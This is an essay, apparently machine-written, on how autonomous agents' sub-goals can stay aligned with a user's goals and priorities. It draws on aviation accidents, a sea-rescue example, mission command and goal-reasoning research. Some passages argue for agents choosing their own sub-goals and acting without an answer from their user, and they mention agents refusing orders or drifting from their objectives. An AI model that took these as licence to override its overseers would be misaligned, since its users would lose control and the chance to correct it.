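# Keeping an autonomous agent's sub-goals aligned with its user's understanding and priorities

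## Sub-goals, current goals and common objectives

An autonomous agent is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out actions on a person's behalf without being told each step. Examples include a drone that plans its own route and a program that takes a request such as "organise the conference" and works out the emails, searches and payments itself. The user is the person who gives the agent its work and answers for the result. Depending on the field, researchers also call this person the operator, the pilot or the commander.

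Users specify less for an agent than for older machinery. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study of how airmen might work with autonomous systems, ranks ways of controlling a machine by how much detail the user has to supply. At one end, the user steers by hand. Supplying somewhat less detail, the user programs each task and its settings, or picks a ready-made sequence from a playbook. At the other end, the user states only a goal, and the system works out the tasks needed to reach it. This generally saves the user work, but the agent then fills in the steps between the request and the result, and each step is a sub-goal.

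An agent's current step often differs from what the user is trying to do at that moment. The step may be what the work needs, or it may take away something the user was counting on. Researchers who study pilots and their automation have written about this problem for decades, but newer agents make it harder to settle at the outset. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that an agent built on a language model chooses its path as it works. It picks intermediate goals, hands off parts of the work and replans as results come in, so an agreement reached at the start may not cover what the agent is doing an hour later.

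### A search at sea

A fishing boat has sunk, and its crew are somewhere in the water. A rescue coordinator on shore directs four drones over sector A, the stretch of sea where the crew most probably are. A software agent flies the drones between instructions, monitors their radio links and can run programs on a computer that the whole rescue centre shares.

The coordinator is trying to finish searching sector A, while the agent is considering two other steps. It could pull one drone out of the search and hold it high up to relay radio signals between the other drones and the shore. It could also start a heavy simulation of how wind and currents carry people through the water, which would tie up the shared computer.

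Both steps are plausible. Stensrud and colleagues (2023) cite the use of drones in difficult rescue operations as an example of work in which people and autonomous systems have to act as a team. *Minimizing Maximum Latency of Task Offloading for Multi-UAV-assisted Maritime Search and Rescue* (2025), an engineering paper on how rescue drones can pass computing work to other machines, describes a rescue centre that assesses the accident and draws up the search plan, while drones and unmanned boats form a chain of relays over long distances. (A UAV, or unmanned aerial vehicle, is a drone.) According to *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026), relay drones can extend communication range by about half. The survey's maritime case, however, uses a drone tethered to a ship, so relaying does not take a drone away from the search. On drift, *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic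 diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident victims* (2026) concerns drone searches that follow a probabilistic model of where a person overboard has gone.

Either step could bring the crew home sooner or leave them in the water longer, and we can't tell which from the description so far.

### How a mission breaks down into goals

The coordinator and the agent are both there to bring about one outcome: the crew out of the water, alive. This is their common objective, which many sources call the mission. Nobody can act on it directly. It has to break down into nearer goals, and those into nearer ones still, until they reach something that a drone or a person can actually do. On paper the result is a tree, here with the common objective at the top:

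- Bring the crew out of the water alive (the common objective)
  - Find them
    - Search sector A (the coordinator's current goal)
    - Estimate where the sea is carrying them (a possible sub-goal of the agent, by way of the drift simulation)
  - Keep drones, ships and shore in contact
    - Strengthen the weak radio link (a possible sub-goal of the agent, by way of the relay)
  - Get a ship or a helicopter to them

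The current goal is what the user is trying to achieve now, on the way to the common objective. A sub-goal is an intermediate state that the agent tries to reach because it expects that state to help achieve the common objective. In the example, the two parties would be on different branches of the tree.

An agent can work on a different branch from its user without conflict, just as an assistant can ring the hospital while the coordinator watches the sea. Conflict arises when the branches need the same resources. Here, searching and relaying need the same drone. The drift simulation competes with the search less obviously, because it shares a computer with the program that picks out heads and life jackets in the drones' pictures. So a sub-goal can be a sound step towards the common objective and still set back the user's current goal. Whether it is worth pursuing depends on how much it contributes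 to the common objective, less what it takes from the other branches.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), which proposes a reference design for agents, separates an agent's mission from its goals because the same mission can succeed through different sets of goals, and goals can change while the mission stays the same. For example, a self-driving car has the same mission on a motorway as in a city centre, but it pursues different goals in each. Sifakis also distinguishes transient goals from invariant ones. A transient goal, such as parking a car, is finished once the agent reaches it. An invariant goal, such as avoiding collisions, has to hold the whole time.

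At sea, searching sector A is a transient goal, while keeping enough charge in every drone for the flight home is an invariant one. The battery rule has no branch of its own because it limits every branch. To someone on shore, a drone that leaves the search line to save its battery can look just like one that has left to do an unrelated task.

People who work together have long handled such clashes by giving way. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues argue that joint work depends on a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to cooperate. Under it, participants typically relax their own shorter-term goals in favour of the team's longer-term ones. The agent may have to give up a useful relay because the coordinator needs the drone, or the coordinator may have to do without a drone because the search will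 fail without the relay. The compact also requires anyone who intends to leave the joint activity to tell the others. By that standard, it is a fault for a drone to leave the line unannounced, even for a good reason.

### Priorities and intent

A tree of goals shows which goal serves which, but not which matters most at the moment. Mission priorities are the user's current ranking of what matters within the common objective, and they can change during the work. Early in the search, covering water may come before everything else. Once a camera picks up a life raft, steady contact with the helicopter may come first, even though the tree itself hasn't changed.

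"As priorities change, goals change," the U.S. Air Force study notes. Its example is a pilot who decides to go around (break off the landing and climb away for another attempt) while the automation is still trying to land. Both still serve the common objective of a safe arrival, but their current goals, which were the same a moment earlier, now conflict.

Changes like this are easy to miss because the old goal usually stays on record. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) finds that goals, plans and roles can persist while their significance for the work changes. For example, "Search sector A" could remain in the agent's instructions long after a sighting elsewhere has made it pointless. The evidence is modest. It consists of qualitative studies of two teams at work and the researchers' account of their own experiments with a shared workspace for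 people and agents. They call the cases illustrative and have not yet tested the framework they draw from them. Still, the basic observation seems hard to dispute.

One way to guard against stale instructions is to tell the agent what they are for. In military command, a statement of the desired outcome and the reason for it, which leaves the method open, is called intent. For example, the intent behind the instruction "Search sector A" might be "Find the crew before nightfall, because they will not survive a night in the water." The instruction alone gives an agent little basis for judging whether to use a drone as a relay, but the intent lets it at least compare how each option affects the chance of finding the crew in time. Even a good statement of intent leaves things out. The coordinator surely also wants to avoid losing a helicopter, but may never think to say so.

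### Situation awareness

The coordinator and the agent can also have different understandings of what is happening. Understanding what is happening is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* appeared, defined the term in 1988. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of the research, uses her definition, which has three levels.

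Level 1 is perception, which means picking up "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". For the coordinator, these include the drones' positions, the state of the sea and the strength of each radio signal. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean, which the U.S. Air Force study ties to what they signify for the mission's goals. A weak signal matters little if the drone is on its way home, but if the drone is over the likeliest patch of water, it may mean that nobody will see its pictures. Level 3 is projection, which means predicting the near future. Here, the coordinator would predict that the link will weaken further and then fail as the search moves further out.

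There is good evidence that awareness in this sense affects performance. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley, which found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, where situation awareness predicted performance.

When Lindley and colleagues write that an agent understands something, they mean the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. They don't claim that it understands as a human does. In this sense, the agent at sea's comprehension of the weak signal is whatever entry in its model of the situation leads it to propose a relay.

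Two further definitions extend the idea to teams. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness that his or her responsibilities require, so a vital fact must be known to the members who need it, not just to someone on the team. Endsley and Jones (2001) defined shared situation awareness as the degree to which members have the same awareness of the parts of the situation that they all need for their decisions. This restriction limits how much the parties have to share. For example, only the agent needs the temperature of every drone's motors, and only the coordinator needs to know which families to call.

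Now suppose that a ship with a powerful radio is about to reach sector A. Both the coordinator and the agent need to know this, since the coordinator's next order and the agent's relay depend on it. If the coordinator heard about the ship by telephone and the agent has no record of it, the relay is reasonable given what the agent knows, but no longer needed. The agent may also have detected a failing link that the coordinator, busy watching the pictures, has not noticed. In that case, the relay is justified but looks like a mistake to the coordinator on shore.

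Such gaps remain even when both parties have the same data. According to the U.S. Air Force study, people who sit together and watch the same displays can interpret them differently because they have different goals and mental models (ideas of how the system and its surroundings work). An agent widens these gaps because it may take in other information and interprets it with computer models that probably do not match the user's mental models.

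The study therefore recommends that airman and machine share their interpretations and projections with each other, along with the raw data. It lists what each should know about the other at each level. Perception covers the other's current goals, comprehension covers how the tasks affect those goals, and projection covers the other's plans and likely next actions. On this account, the agent's sub-goal is part of the situation the user has to be aware of.

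How far all this applies to agents is less certain. Most of the research on shared awareness concerns teams of people, and the National Academies committee listed how much of it a person and an AI system need as a question for further study. Lou and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing from theory and without an experiment that a user and an agent can have shared awareness while the user loses real oversight. Two parties can also agree on a wrong picture of the situation. Even when the shared picture is accurate, they can disagree about priorities. The coordinator and the agent may both expect the link to fail and both know that no ship is near, yet rank coverage and contact differently, and more data about the sea will not resolve that disagreement.

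### Three questions and three views

The search raises three questions that apply whenever an agent works for someone: whether the agent's sub-goal helps, how the user would know, and what the user can do about it.

Whether the relay helps depends on the circumstances. It may save the search if the link is about to fail and no ship is coming, but if the ship is close, it leaves a gap in the search for no benefit. Similarly, the value of the drift simulation depends on whether it finishes in time to change where the drones look, and on what the computer would otherwise be doing.

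Knowing what the agent is doing depends on observability. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) ask that users be able to see what automated agents are doing and what they will do next, in relation to the state of the work. The agent's two options differ sharply in how visible they are. The coordinator would see on the map that a drone had left the line, but nothing would show that the simulation was running. All four drones would stay in place, and the coordinator might notice at most that the picture analysis had become slow.

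Directability is how readily a user can change what an agent is doing as conditions and priorities change. Christoffersen and Woods treat it as the necessary partner of observability, since seeing a problem is of little use to someone who cannot step in. If the coordinator steps in late, they can call the drone back but cannot recover the searching it would have done in the meantime. Klein, Woods and colleagues would involve people earlier, by having agents make their current and potential goals known so that the right people can negotiate over them. If an agent proposes a relay before any drone has moved, the coordinator can refuse it with much less disruption to the search.

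There are three main views of how an agent and its user should stay aligned. The first is that they should pursue the same current goal at all times and change it together. The second is that the user should state an intent and let the agent choose its own sub-goals to achieve it. The third is that the user should set rules in advance, in a working agreement, for which tasks the agent may take on, how it may do them, and with what authority.

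## The view that agent and user should pursue the same current goal

This view, the most demanding of the three for the agent, holds that the agent should pursue whatever goal the user is pursuing at that moment. The 2015 U.S. Air Force study applies it to airmen and their machines, which have to be "focused on supporting the same goals which can dynamically change." Their goals have to match at the start of a flight and again each time the pilot's priorities shift.

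Part of the reason is that the Air Force wants control of a task, a subsystem or a whole vehicle to pass back and forth between airman and machine as circumstances change. A pilot might hand the aircraft to the autopilot for a minute to deal with a warning light, then take it back. If the autopilot had spent that minute pursuing a different goal, the pilot would take back an aircraft in the wrong place, perhaps without realising it. Several decades of research also show that people who oversee automation are slow to notice when something has gone wrong, and then slow to work out what.

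An agent and its user can share an overall objective and still have conflicting current goals. In the study's example, a pilot goes around while the automation is still trying to land. The pilot needs more thrust and a raised nose, but the automation keeps the aircraft on its descent.

The Air Force lists four things that airman and machine have to keep shared:

- Goals, meaning what both are trying to achieve now.
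- The allocation of functions, meaning who is doing which job at present and how able each is to do it.
- Decisions, including strategies and plans, so that each can fit related work around the other's choices.
- Tasks, meaning what the other has done so far and how well it is working.

Only the goals have to be the same. The other three can differ, but each party has to know what the other is doing. In the search at sea, the coordinator could study the pictures while the agent steered the drones, as long as both were trying to search sector A. The agent could not send a drone to relay signals until the coordinator agreed that radio contact now mattered more than coverage.

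To share its user's current goal, an agent would need to do more than follow orders. The Air Force asks for systems that can hold several goals, re-rank them as the situation changes and work with their operators to align them. It also asks designers to display the system's current goals and intended actions clearly, and to avoid giving the system many modes. A mode is a setting, such as "land" or "go around", that determines which rules the automation follows, and it is the closest thing an airliner's autopilot has to a current goal.

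### China Airlines Flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The crew were trying to land while the automation was flying a go-around, the reverse of the Air Force's example. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the final 100 seconds from the flight data and cockpit voice recorders.

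Two surfaces in the tail, the elevators and the horizontal stabilizer, were central to the accident. When a pilot pushes or pulls the control wheel, the elevators move and lower or raise the nose. They are hinged to the stabilizer, a much larger surface that the autopilot tilts on its own. In normal flight the two stay closely in line.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, at night and in good visibility. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits below the knobs of the thrust levers and moves in the same direction as a hand closing around them. Thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain saw that he had triggered the lever and told him to disengage it.

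Thirteen seconds after the slip, both autopilots came on. It is unclear from the recordings who engaged them, but the commission thought the crew may have wanted help returning to the path. Because the system was still in go-around mode, the autopilots began to fly a go-around. The first officer was pushing the nose down on the captain's orders, moving the elevators one way while the autopilots tilted the stabilizer the other way, almost to its limit. At first the two movements roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft began to descend again.

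The first officer switched the autopilots off after half a minute, but the stabilizer stayed where they had left it. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. A function meant to prevent stalls then added thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft still climbed. Eight seconds later he gave up the landing and called for a go-around. With full thrust and the stabilizer still in the same position, the aircraft pitched up to about 53 degrees, stalled and fell beside the runway.

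The crew knew the aircraft was in go-around mode. The mode was on their display, and the captain pointed it out twice more. But they apparently didn't know how to change it. They had to select other modes first, and the commission concluded that they had probably just pressed the button for landing, which had no effect.

The pilots missed how the automation was pursuing its goal. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish whether the captain knew that the autopilots were on. He may have known but believed that the first officer had already left go-around mode, or he may have thought that a pilot could safely overpower them. Nothing in the cockpit drew attention to the stabilizer. Its indicators were on the central pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus's original design included a warning sound whenever the stabilizer moved. British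 regulators asked Airbus to reduce the sound during automatic landings, and in response Airbus removed it whenever the autopilots were flying.

The autopilots also failed to give way. According to *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's study of the accident, a push of more than 15 kilograms on the wheel disconnected the autopilot in every mode except landing and go-around. In those two modes, the pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. The design rested on an assumption that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long.

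Crews had already done so in three earlier incidents. In 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would have made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed the same way in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus labelled the change "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers needed repair. The first officer's struggle took place well above 400 feet, so the modification would probably have ended it.

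The crash is good evidence that conflicting goals are dangerous when two parties operate the same controls. If the automation had gone back to landing when the captain first objected, the stabilizer would not have moved against the crew. By the end, the captain also wanted to go around, but the stabilizer was still where the earlier conflict had left it.

### What the Basic Compact asks of each party

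Research on human teamwork supports a milder form of the view. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes what people commit to when they enter the Basic Compact, the mostly unspoken agreement to work together. One example is a two-car convoy. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who knows the way and is driving somewhere near his home.

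For the convoy to work, Alice has to drive more slowly, pay closer attention, avoid weaving around knots of traffic, and pass up a shorter route that would be hard to follow. Bob gives up choosing his own route. Each must also tell the other before leaving the convoy.

However, Alice and Bob are still driving to their own destinations, and neither adopts the other's goal. The compact requires only "some degree of goal alignment", and the longer-term goals it serves may be shared, as in a relay team, or individual. Drivers on a motorway, for example, coordinate constantly but share little more than a wish not to crash. For this reason, Klein and colleagues criticise definitions of coordination that rest on a common goal, including one that Klein had proposed three years earlier. They argue that such definitions miss how several goals interact and conflict.

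The convoy can fail even though the two goals are compatible. Suppose a friend arranges it and Bob isn't sure that Alice has agreed. When she turns down side streets, he may think she is lost and drop out. If he takes a wrong turn, she may think he now knows the way and leave him behind. A direct agreement at the start would prevent many such misreadings, but Klein and colleagues also expect the parties to keep renewing the compact and to repair misunderstandings as they find them.

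The same circle of researchers turned these ideas into ten challenges for automation. An agent would have to take part in a Basic Compact, model people's intentions, behave predictably, accept direction, reveal its own status and intentions, interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention, and limit the effort of coordinating. Goal negotiation bears most directly on the question here, and it presupposes that goals will sometimes differ.

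The autopilots at Nagoya could not have met this standard, because they could not recognize that the pilot's steady push meant he wanted to land, let alone propose a way out. The researchers thought in 2004 that no automation then foreseeable could fully enter the kind of compact that people make with each other. An agent built on a language model can at least discuss its goals in ordinary words, but it may still not give up a goal when the user needs something else.

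### How closely the goals have to match

The National Academies committee took a similar position in 2022. Its report says that effective teammates need aligned goals, but adds that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear." In the committee's account, a team is more than a group because its members have different roles and depend on one another. This makes alignment hard to define, since goals tied to different roles can diverge. For example, when one person flies the aircraft and another navigates, each has goals that come with the job.

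The committee says that good teammates understand the team's overall goal, but their individual goals may differ as long as they do not conflict. This is less restrictive than the Air Force's rule but harder to apply, since someone has to work out whether two different goals conflict. In the search at sea, an agent that charges spare batteries while the coordinator searches has a different goal, but it does not interfere with the search. With the drift simulation, neither the agent nor the coordinator can tell whether their goals conflict without checking the shared computer.

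The committee was giving its expert judgement here, and it acknowledged that it had little evidence. It listed methods for aligning goals among the main research gaps, especially for large, distributed teams that work together for long periods. It also suggested that an AI system might help by alerting a team when its members' goals conflict.

Lou and colleagues raise a further problem in their 2026 paper, which extends the theory of team situation awareness to agents whose objectives can change. They describe three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about the agent's course of action, which takes shape only as the agent works. The second is about its output, because a fluent plan or explanation may have little evidence behind it. The third is about what governs the agent from one session to the next. A new model version, a changed developer instruction, access to more tools or accumulated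 memory can all alter how the agent behaves, sometimes without the user's knowledge.

An airline pilot can look up the autopilot's modes in a manual, but no such list exists for an agent that forms its own intermediate goals, so matching goals with it has to be continuous. Lou and colleagues agree with the Air Force on this point, writing that alignment must be "continuously sustained as plans unfold and priorities shift."

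They doubt, however, that repeated checking will always bring the two sides closer, as it tends to do in human teams. They worry that updating may instead widen the gap, partly because the agent and the user are forming models of each other at the same time. For example, a coordinator might twice call a drone back from the edge of sector A because its battery was low. The agent could infer that the coordinator no longer cares about the edge and stop sending drones there. The coordinator, seeing no more drones there, could then assume that the edge had been covered. The argument is theoretical, and how often such spirals occur in practice is an open question.

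### Failures from different goals and from hidden differences

If the strict view were right, failures would result from differences between the agent's and the user's current goals, and would become rare once those goals matched. The aviation record only partly fits this prediction.

Some failures begin with different goals, even when nobody has hidden anything. In September 1993, the automatic flight system of an Air France Boeing 747 approaching Tahiti started a go-around while the pilot meant to land. According to the FAA, the pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued the approach. During the landing, one lever slipped from his grip and its engine went to full forward thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway into a lagoon, and four people had minor injuries. The pilot could feel the automation working against him, but the conflict continued because he was overpowering the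 automation without having switched it off.

An Airbus A310 nearly crashed in Moscow in 1991 even though its crew and autopilot had the same current goal. Air traffic control told the crew to go around, and they selected go-around mode themselves. But the pilot thought the nose was rising too far and pushed the wheel forward. The autopilot then tilted the stabilizer the other way, as happened at Nagoya three years later. The aircraft pitched up to about 88 degrees and stalled, then climbed and fell several more times before the crew recovered it. The only conflict was over how steeply to climb, and the crew did not recognise that the autopilot had moved the stabilizer.

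Teams can also fail when their members share a goal and don't conflict over the controls. The National Academies committee describes a study in which a software teammate helped people operate a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on targets. Over time, the people adopted the software's way of working, and coordination broke down across the whole team.

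Conversely, a difference in goals can save the user. F-16 fighters carry a system that detects an impending collision with the ground. If the pilot does not pull up, the system takes control at the last possible instant, flies the aircraft clear and returns control with the wings level. The pilot may be intent on a target, or unconscious. A system that always shared the pilot's current goal would let the aircraft crash. The U.S. Air Force is the view's main proponent, but it cites this system with approval and makes exceptions that let autonomy act on its own when there is no time for the pilot to respond or when serious harm is imminent.

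These cases suggest that a difference in goals is most dangerous when both parties are acting on the same thing and at least one of them cannot see, or cannot stop, what the other is doing. The remedies that followed the Nagoya crash fit this reading. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board asked for autopilots that disconnect when the pilot pushes hard enough, in any mode and at any height, a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moves, and better training. The first two requests correspond to what Christoffersen and Woods call directability and observability. None of the three required the autopilot to work out what the crew wanted, which is a much harder problem.

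Still, it is safer for the machine to adopt the user's goal or give up control when the two share one set of controls and events move quickly. The Nagoya crew had 100 seconds between the slip and the crash, which left little time to negotiate. The strict rule also suits a drone over the most likely patch of water, because it cannot search and relay at the same time.

But applying the rule to everything an agent does would waste much of what the agent can offer. If the radio link at sea is failing and the coordinator has not noticed, an agent that may work only on the coordinator's current goal has no reason to prepare for the failure, even by readying a spare drone that nobody is using.

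## The view that agents should choose their own sub-goals under a stated intent

On this view, the user states an intent and the agent chooses its own sub-goals to achieve it. The two have to agree on where the work is heading and what matters most, but they can work on different steps. For example, the agent may prepare a spare drone in case a radio fails while the user works on something else.

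### Why different sub-goals can serve one objective

The simplest reason to let agents choose their own sub-goals is division of labour. Ryan Quandt of Claremont Graduate University gave a military example in his 2023 review of the National Academies report. Ground troops try to secure a position while pilots try to destroy a target. The troops cannot secure the position until the target is gone, so the mission needs both aims. If everyone had to share one current goal, part of the force would have nothing useful to do.

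Quandt then supposes that the enemy has already abandoned the target. Both aims now have to change, because the pilots would be bombing an empty site and the soldiers would be waiting for a strike that no longer matters. The aims differ, but both depend on the enemy still being at the target. If the soldiers see the enemy leave and don't tell the pilots, the pilots will keep pursuing a sub-goal that no longer makes sense.

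Some sub-goals help only later. Charging spare batteries doesn't help the drones search their current stretch of water, but without it the search may stop at dusk. The drift simulation would also help later, since its results would determine where the drones go after sector A. A coordinator concentrating on the pictures may not think of either task in time.

Agents also detect events that their users miss, such as the failing radio link. If the agent at sea could act only on what the coordinator had already noticed, much of its monitoring would be wasted.

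### When a sub-goal helps the mission

None of this means that every sub-goal an agent thinks up is a good one. As an illustration, we can say that a sub-goal serves the mission if the expected value of the mission is higher with it than without it, after costs:

expected value with the sub-goal − costs > expected value without it

The value has to reflect the user's current priorities, not a ranking the agent made up. The costs are those the expected values leave out, such as the coordinator's time. "Without it" means whatever the drones and computers would otherwise be doing, since they would rarely be idle.

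We can apply the condition to the relay using invented numbers. If we count a rescue as 1 and a failure as 0, the expected value is the chance of success. For the rescue to succeed, a drone has to pass over the crew and its pictures have to reach the shore. If these two events are independent, we can multiply their chances to get the chance of success.

| Situation | What the drones do | Chance of a find | Chance the link works | Chance of success |
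|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ship nearby | All four search | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| No ship nearby | Three search, one relays | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 |
| Ship already relaying | All four search | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Ship already relaying | Three search, one relays | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.4275 |

With no ship nearby, moving one drone to act as a relay makes a find slightly less likely but the link much more reliable. The chance of success rises from 35% to 42.75%, so the move is worthwhile unless its other drawbacks outweigh that gain. If a ship is already relaying, an agent that moves the drone for the same reason does harm, because the drone adds nothing to the link and the chance of success falls from 47.5% to 42.75%.

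The result also depends on how accurately the agent estimates the link's reliability. The relay helps only if the link would otherwise work less than 85.5% of the time, because 0.50 × 0.855 equals 0.4275. If the agent estimates 70% when the true figure is 90%, using the relay will weaken the search even though the agent's calculation shows an improvement.

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the ship is there and puts the chance at 50%. Leaving all four drones searching then succeeds 41.25% of the time on average, which is slightly worse than relaying. If the agent asks the coordinator and gets an answer at once, it can choose the better option in each case, and the average rises to about 45%. If nobody answers, moving the drone is the better choice on these numbers.

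### Mission command

Armies had to decide how much to leave to subordinates long before software designers did. Their best-known answer is mission command, which grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army. An order in this style states the mission, the intent behind it, the forces available and any essential limits, such as a deadline or a boundary. The subordinate chooses the method and should adapt as circumstances change.

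Under the U.S. Army's definition, quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), a commander's intent should help subordinates achieve the desired results "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned." According to an old maxim reprinted in Small Wars Journal, the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each lower level adding whatever further precision it thinks necessary.

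For the search at sea, such an order would state the intent of finding the crew before nightfall, then the means and the limits: "You have four drones. Keep each one charged for the flight home, and stay clear of the helicopter's route." It would not specify how many drones should search, so the agent could use one as a relay while the link was failing and return it to the search once the ship arrived, without a new instruction.

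Commanders who give such orders keep their authority. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the U.S. Army's announcement of its 2019 manual, describes mission command as the Army's approach to command and control, a term the manual brought back. In the German tradition, the leader on the spot judged whether an order still fitted the situation, but had to justify any departure from it afterwards.

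Historians doubt that armies practised this as widely as its reputation suggests. At Königgrätz in 1866, a Prussian victory over Austria that supporters often cite, Prince Frederick Charles, who commanded one of the Prussian armies, attacked too early on his own initiative. Prussia might have lost the battle if another of its armies had not arrived in time. By some accounts, he neither understood the overall strategy well nor liked the parts he did understand, so it is hard to say he was acting within his superior's intent.

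The historian Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions in the Second World War gives a different reason for doubt. He found that independent action at the tactical level was the exception. Commanders led from the front and had better communications than before, so they could supervise their subordinates closely. A German training document from 1944 put departures from orders at about 5%. Senior officers exceeded their orders more readily, which Sigg attributed partly to ambition and rivalry.

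Present-day armies have trouble with it too. General Townsend, who headed the U.S. Army's training command, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. A 2020 study of Swedish company commanders found little tolerance for failure and a heavy administrative load, neither of which encourages initiative. The approach succeeded in Bosnia in the 1990s, where the leaders of a Swedish-led United Nations battalion disregarded orders that conflicted with their mission of protecting civilians.

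The military record supports this view less strongly than the doctrine's fame suggests. The German army tied the idea to a reform of officer education, and it counted on officers who had trained together to read an order in much the same way. A coordinator and a newly installed agent have no such shared training. Independence may also matter less when communications are good. Between the wars, writers in German military journals were already debating whether radio had reduced the need for it.

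### Goal reasoning

Planning researchers have tried to build the subordinate's role in mission command into software. They use the term "goal reasoning" for an agent's ability to form, rank, suspend and drop its own goals as events unfold. In ordinary planning, a person supplies the goal and the software only looks for a way to reach it.

David Aha of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory reviewed his group's work on such agents. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) considers them most useful when the operator is not always available to direct them and nobody can specify in advance which goal they should pursue in every situation they might meet.

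The group's simplest design is goal-driven autonomy. The group tried it on a small underwater vehicle with orders to travel to a starting point, survey an area as if for mines, and return to its launch point. During the survey, a surface vessel that the plan had not allowed for came within range. The software worked through the following steps:

1. **Expectation.** The planner produces a sequence of actions, along with a prediction of what the vehicle should observe after each one. Here it predicted an undisturbed survey.
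2. **Discrepancy.** The software compares its observations with the prediction. Engine noise, or the pings of another vessel's sonar, did not match.
3. **Explanation.** The software looks for a cause. It attributed engine noise to a vessel nearby, and pings to a hostile vessel that was hunting for it.
4. **New goal.** If the explanation calls for one, the software forms a goal. Engine noise alone led to no new goal. Pings led to the goal of retreating to a safe point, with a high priority.
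5. **Goal management.** The software ranks all its goals by priority and plans for the highest. Retreat came out above the survey. Once the pings stopped, the explanation no longer included a hostile vessel, so the vehicle went back and finished the survey.

The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in six trials in Chesapeake Bay, three of which included a hostile vessel. Retreating delayed the survey but kept the vehicle able to complete it, which an operator out of radio contact would presumably have wanted.

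These were easy tests, though. Even in the bay, the other vessel and its sonar were simulated, and the water was calm. More importantly, the researchers had decided beforehand that the right response to pings was to retreat, and had written that into the rules. The trials show that the method works on a real vehicle with little computing power, but they are much weaker evidence of whether an agent would choose well in a situation its designers had not foreseen.

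Aha's group also built a program to fly unmanned wingmen in simulated air combat. The program changes its goal when the human pilot orders it to, when it has achieved the current goal, when it predicts failure, or when a better opportunity appears. In 200 four-against-four battles against a program designed with the help of former fighter pilots, it won 165 and lost 5. It changed goals about five times as often as a version that could detect only one kind of surprise, an incoming missile.

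Fighter pilots who led teams of these simulated wingmen said the program reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions. Their reports are encouraging, but the win rates measure success in combat, not whether a pilot could keep track of wingmen that change goals so often.

### Keeping the user's limits attached to a goal

Forming a new goal is a drastic response to a surprise, and often an agent only needs to adjust its plan. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, a 2014 paper from the same laboratory by Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, describes a lifecycle for goals that includes milder responses. An agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into possible plans, commits to one plan and dispatches it for execution. If something notable happens along the way, the agent evaluates what it means for the goal.

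In their example, wind or current is pushing a vehicle off course. If the deviation doesn't matter, the vehicle can continue. Otherwise, it can repair the plan, for instance by allowing more time, or plan again from scratch if an obstacle is in the way. It can also defer the goal until conditions improve, drop it, or replace it with another.

Throughout this process, each goal has constraints. Some come from whoever assigned the goal, such as a human operator, and the agent adds others as it works out the details. Constraints can concern time, the order of steps, resources or computing use. Hard constraints must hold at all times, while soft ones should hold if possible. In the search at sea, "keep enough charge to fly home" would be a hard constraint from the coordinator, and "stay near the planned search line" a soft one.

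Separating these constraints by origin is useful for the intent view because it gives the agent a record of which limits it may reconsider and which belong to the user. But it protects only the limits the user has stated.

Aha's group used the lifecycle in a program that directed two vehicles in a simulated disaster. The vehicles had to search an airport and two office buildings for an important person and set up communications. The program measured progress by how much of each search path the vehicles had yet to cover, and it reviewed the goal when progress fell to the worst level the plan allowed. It completed more goals in changing conditions when it had its full set of responses. Because one measure governed all these decisions, the program could also use it to show the operator why a search was being reconsidered.

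Aha nevertheless calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and asks how anyone can guarantee that an agent's new goals will fit its operator's intent. Most goal reasoning agents obey the operator and consider other objectives only when nobody is available to consult. Aha also sees a use for agents that object to or refuse an order, which raises the separate question of whether the agent or the operator should prevail.

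Most AI systems today don't choose their main objective. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they are still mostly reactive, driven by prompts, preset objectives or rewards. But agents built on language models do choose their own intermediate steps, and over a long task they may drift from the objective they were given.

### An assistant that forms goals of its own

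The Navy's underwater vehicles can be out of contact for weeks, but an office assistant's user is usually at the same computer. SRI, a research institute in California, worked on office assistants of this kind. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) starts with tasks that the user hands over. The assistant it describes has a belief-desire-intention design, which separates what an agent takes to be true, which outcomes it favours and what it has committed to doing.

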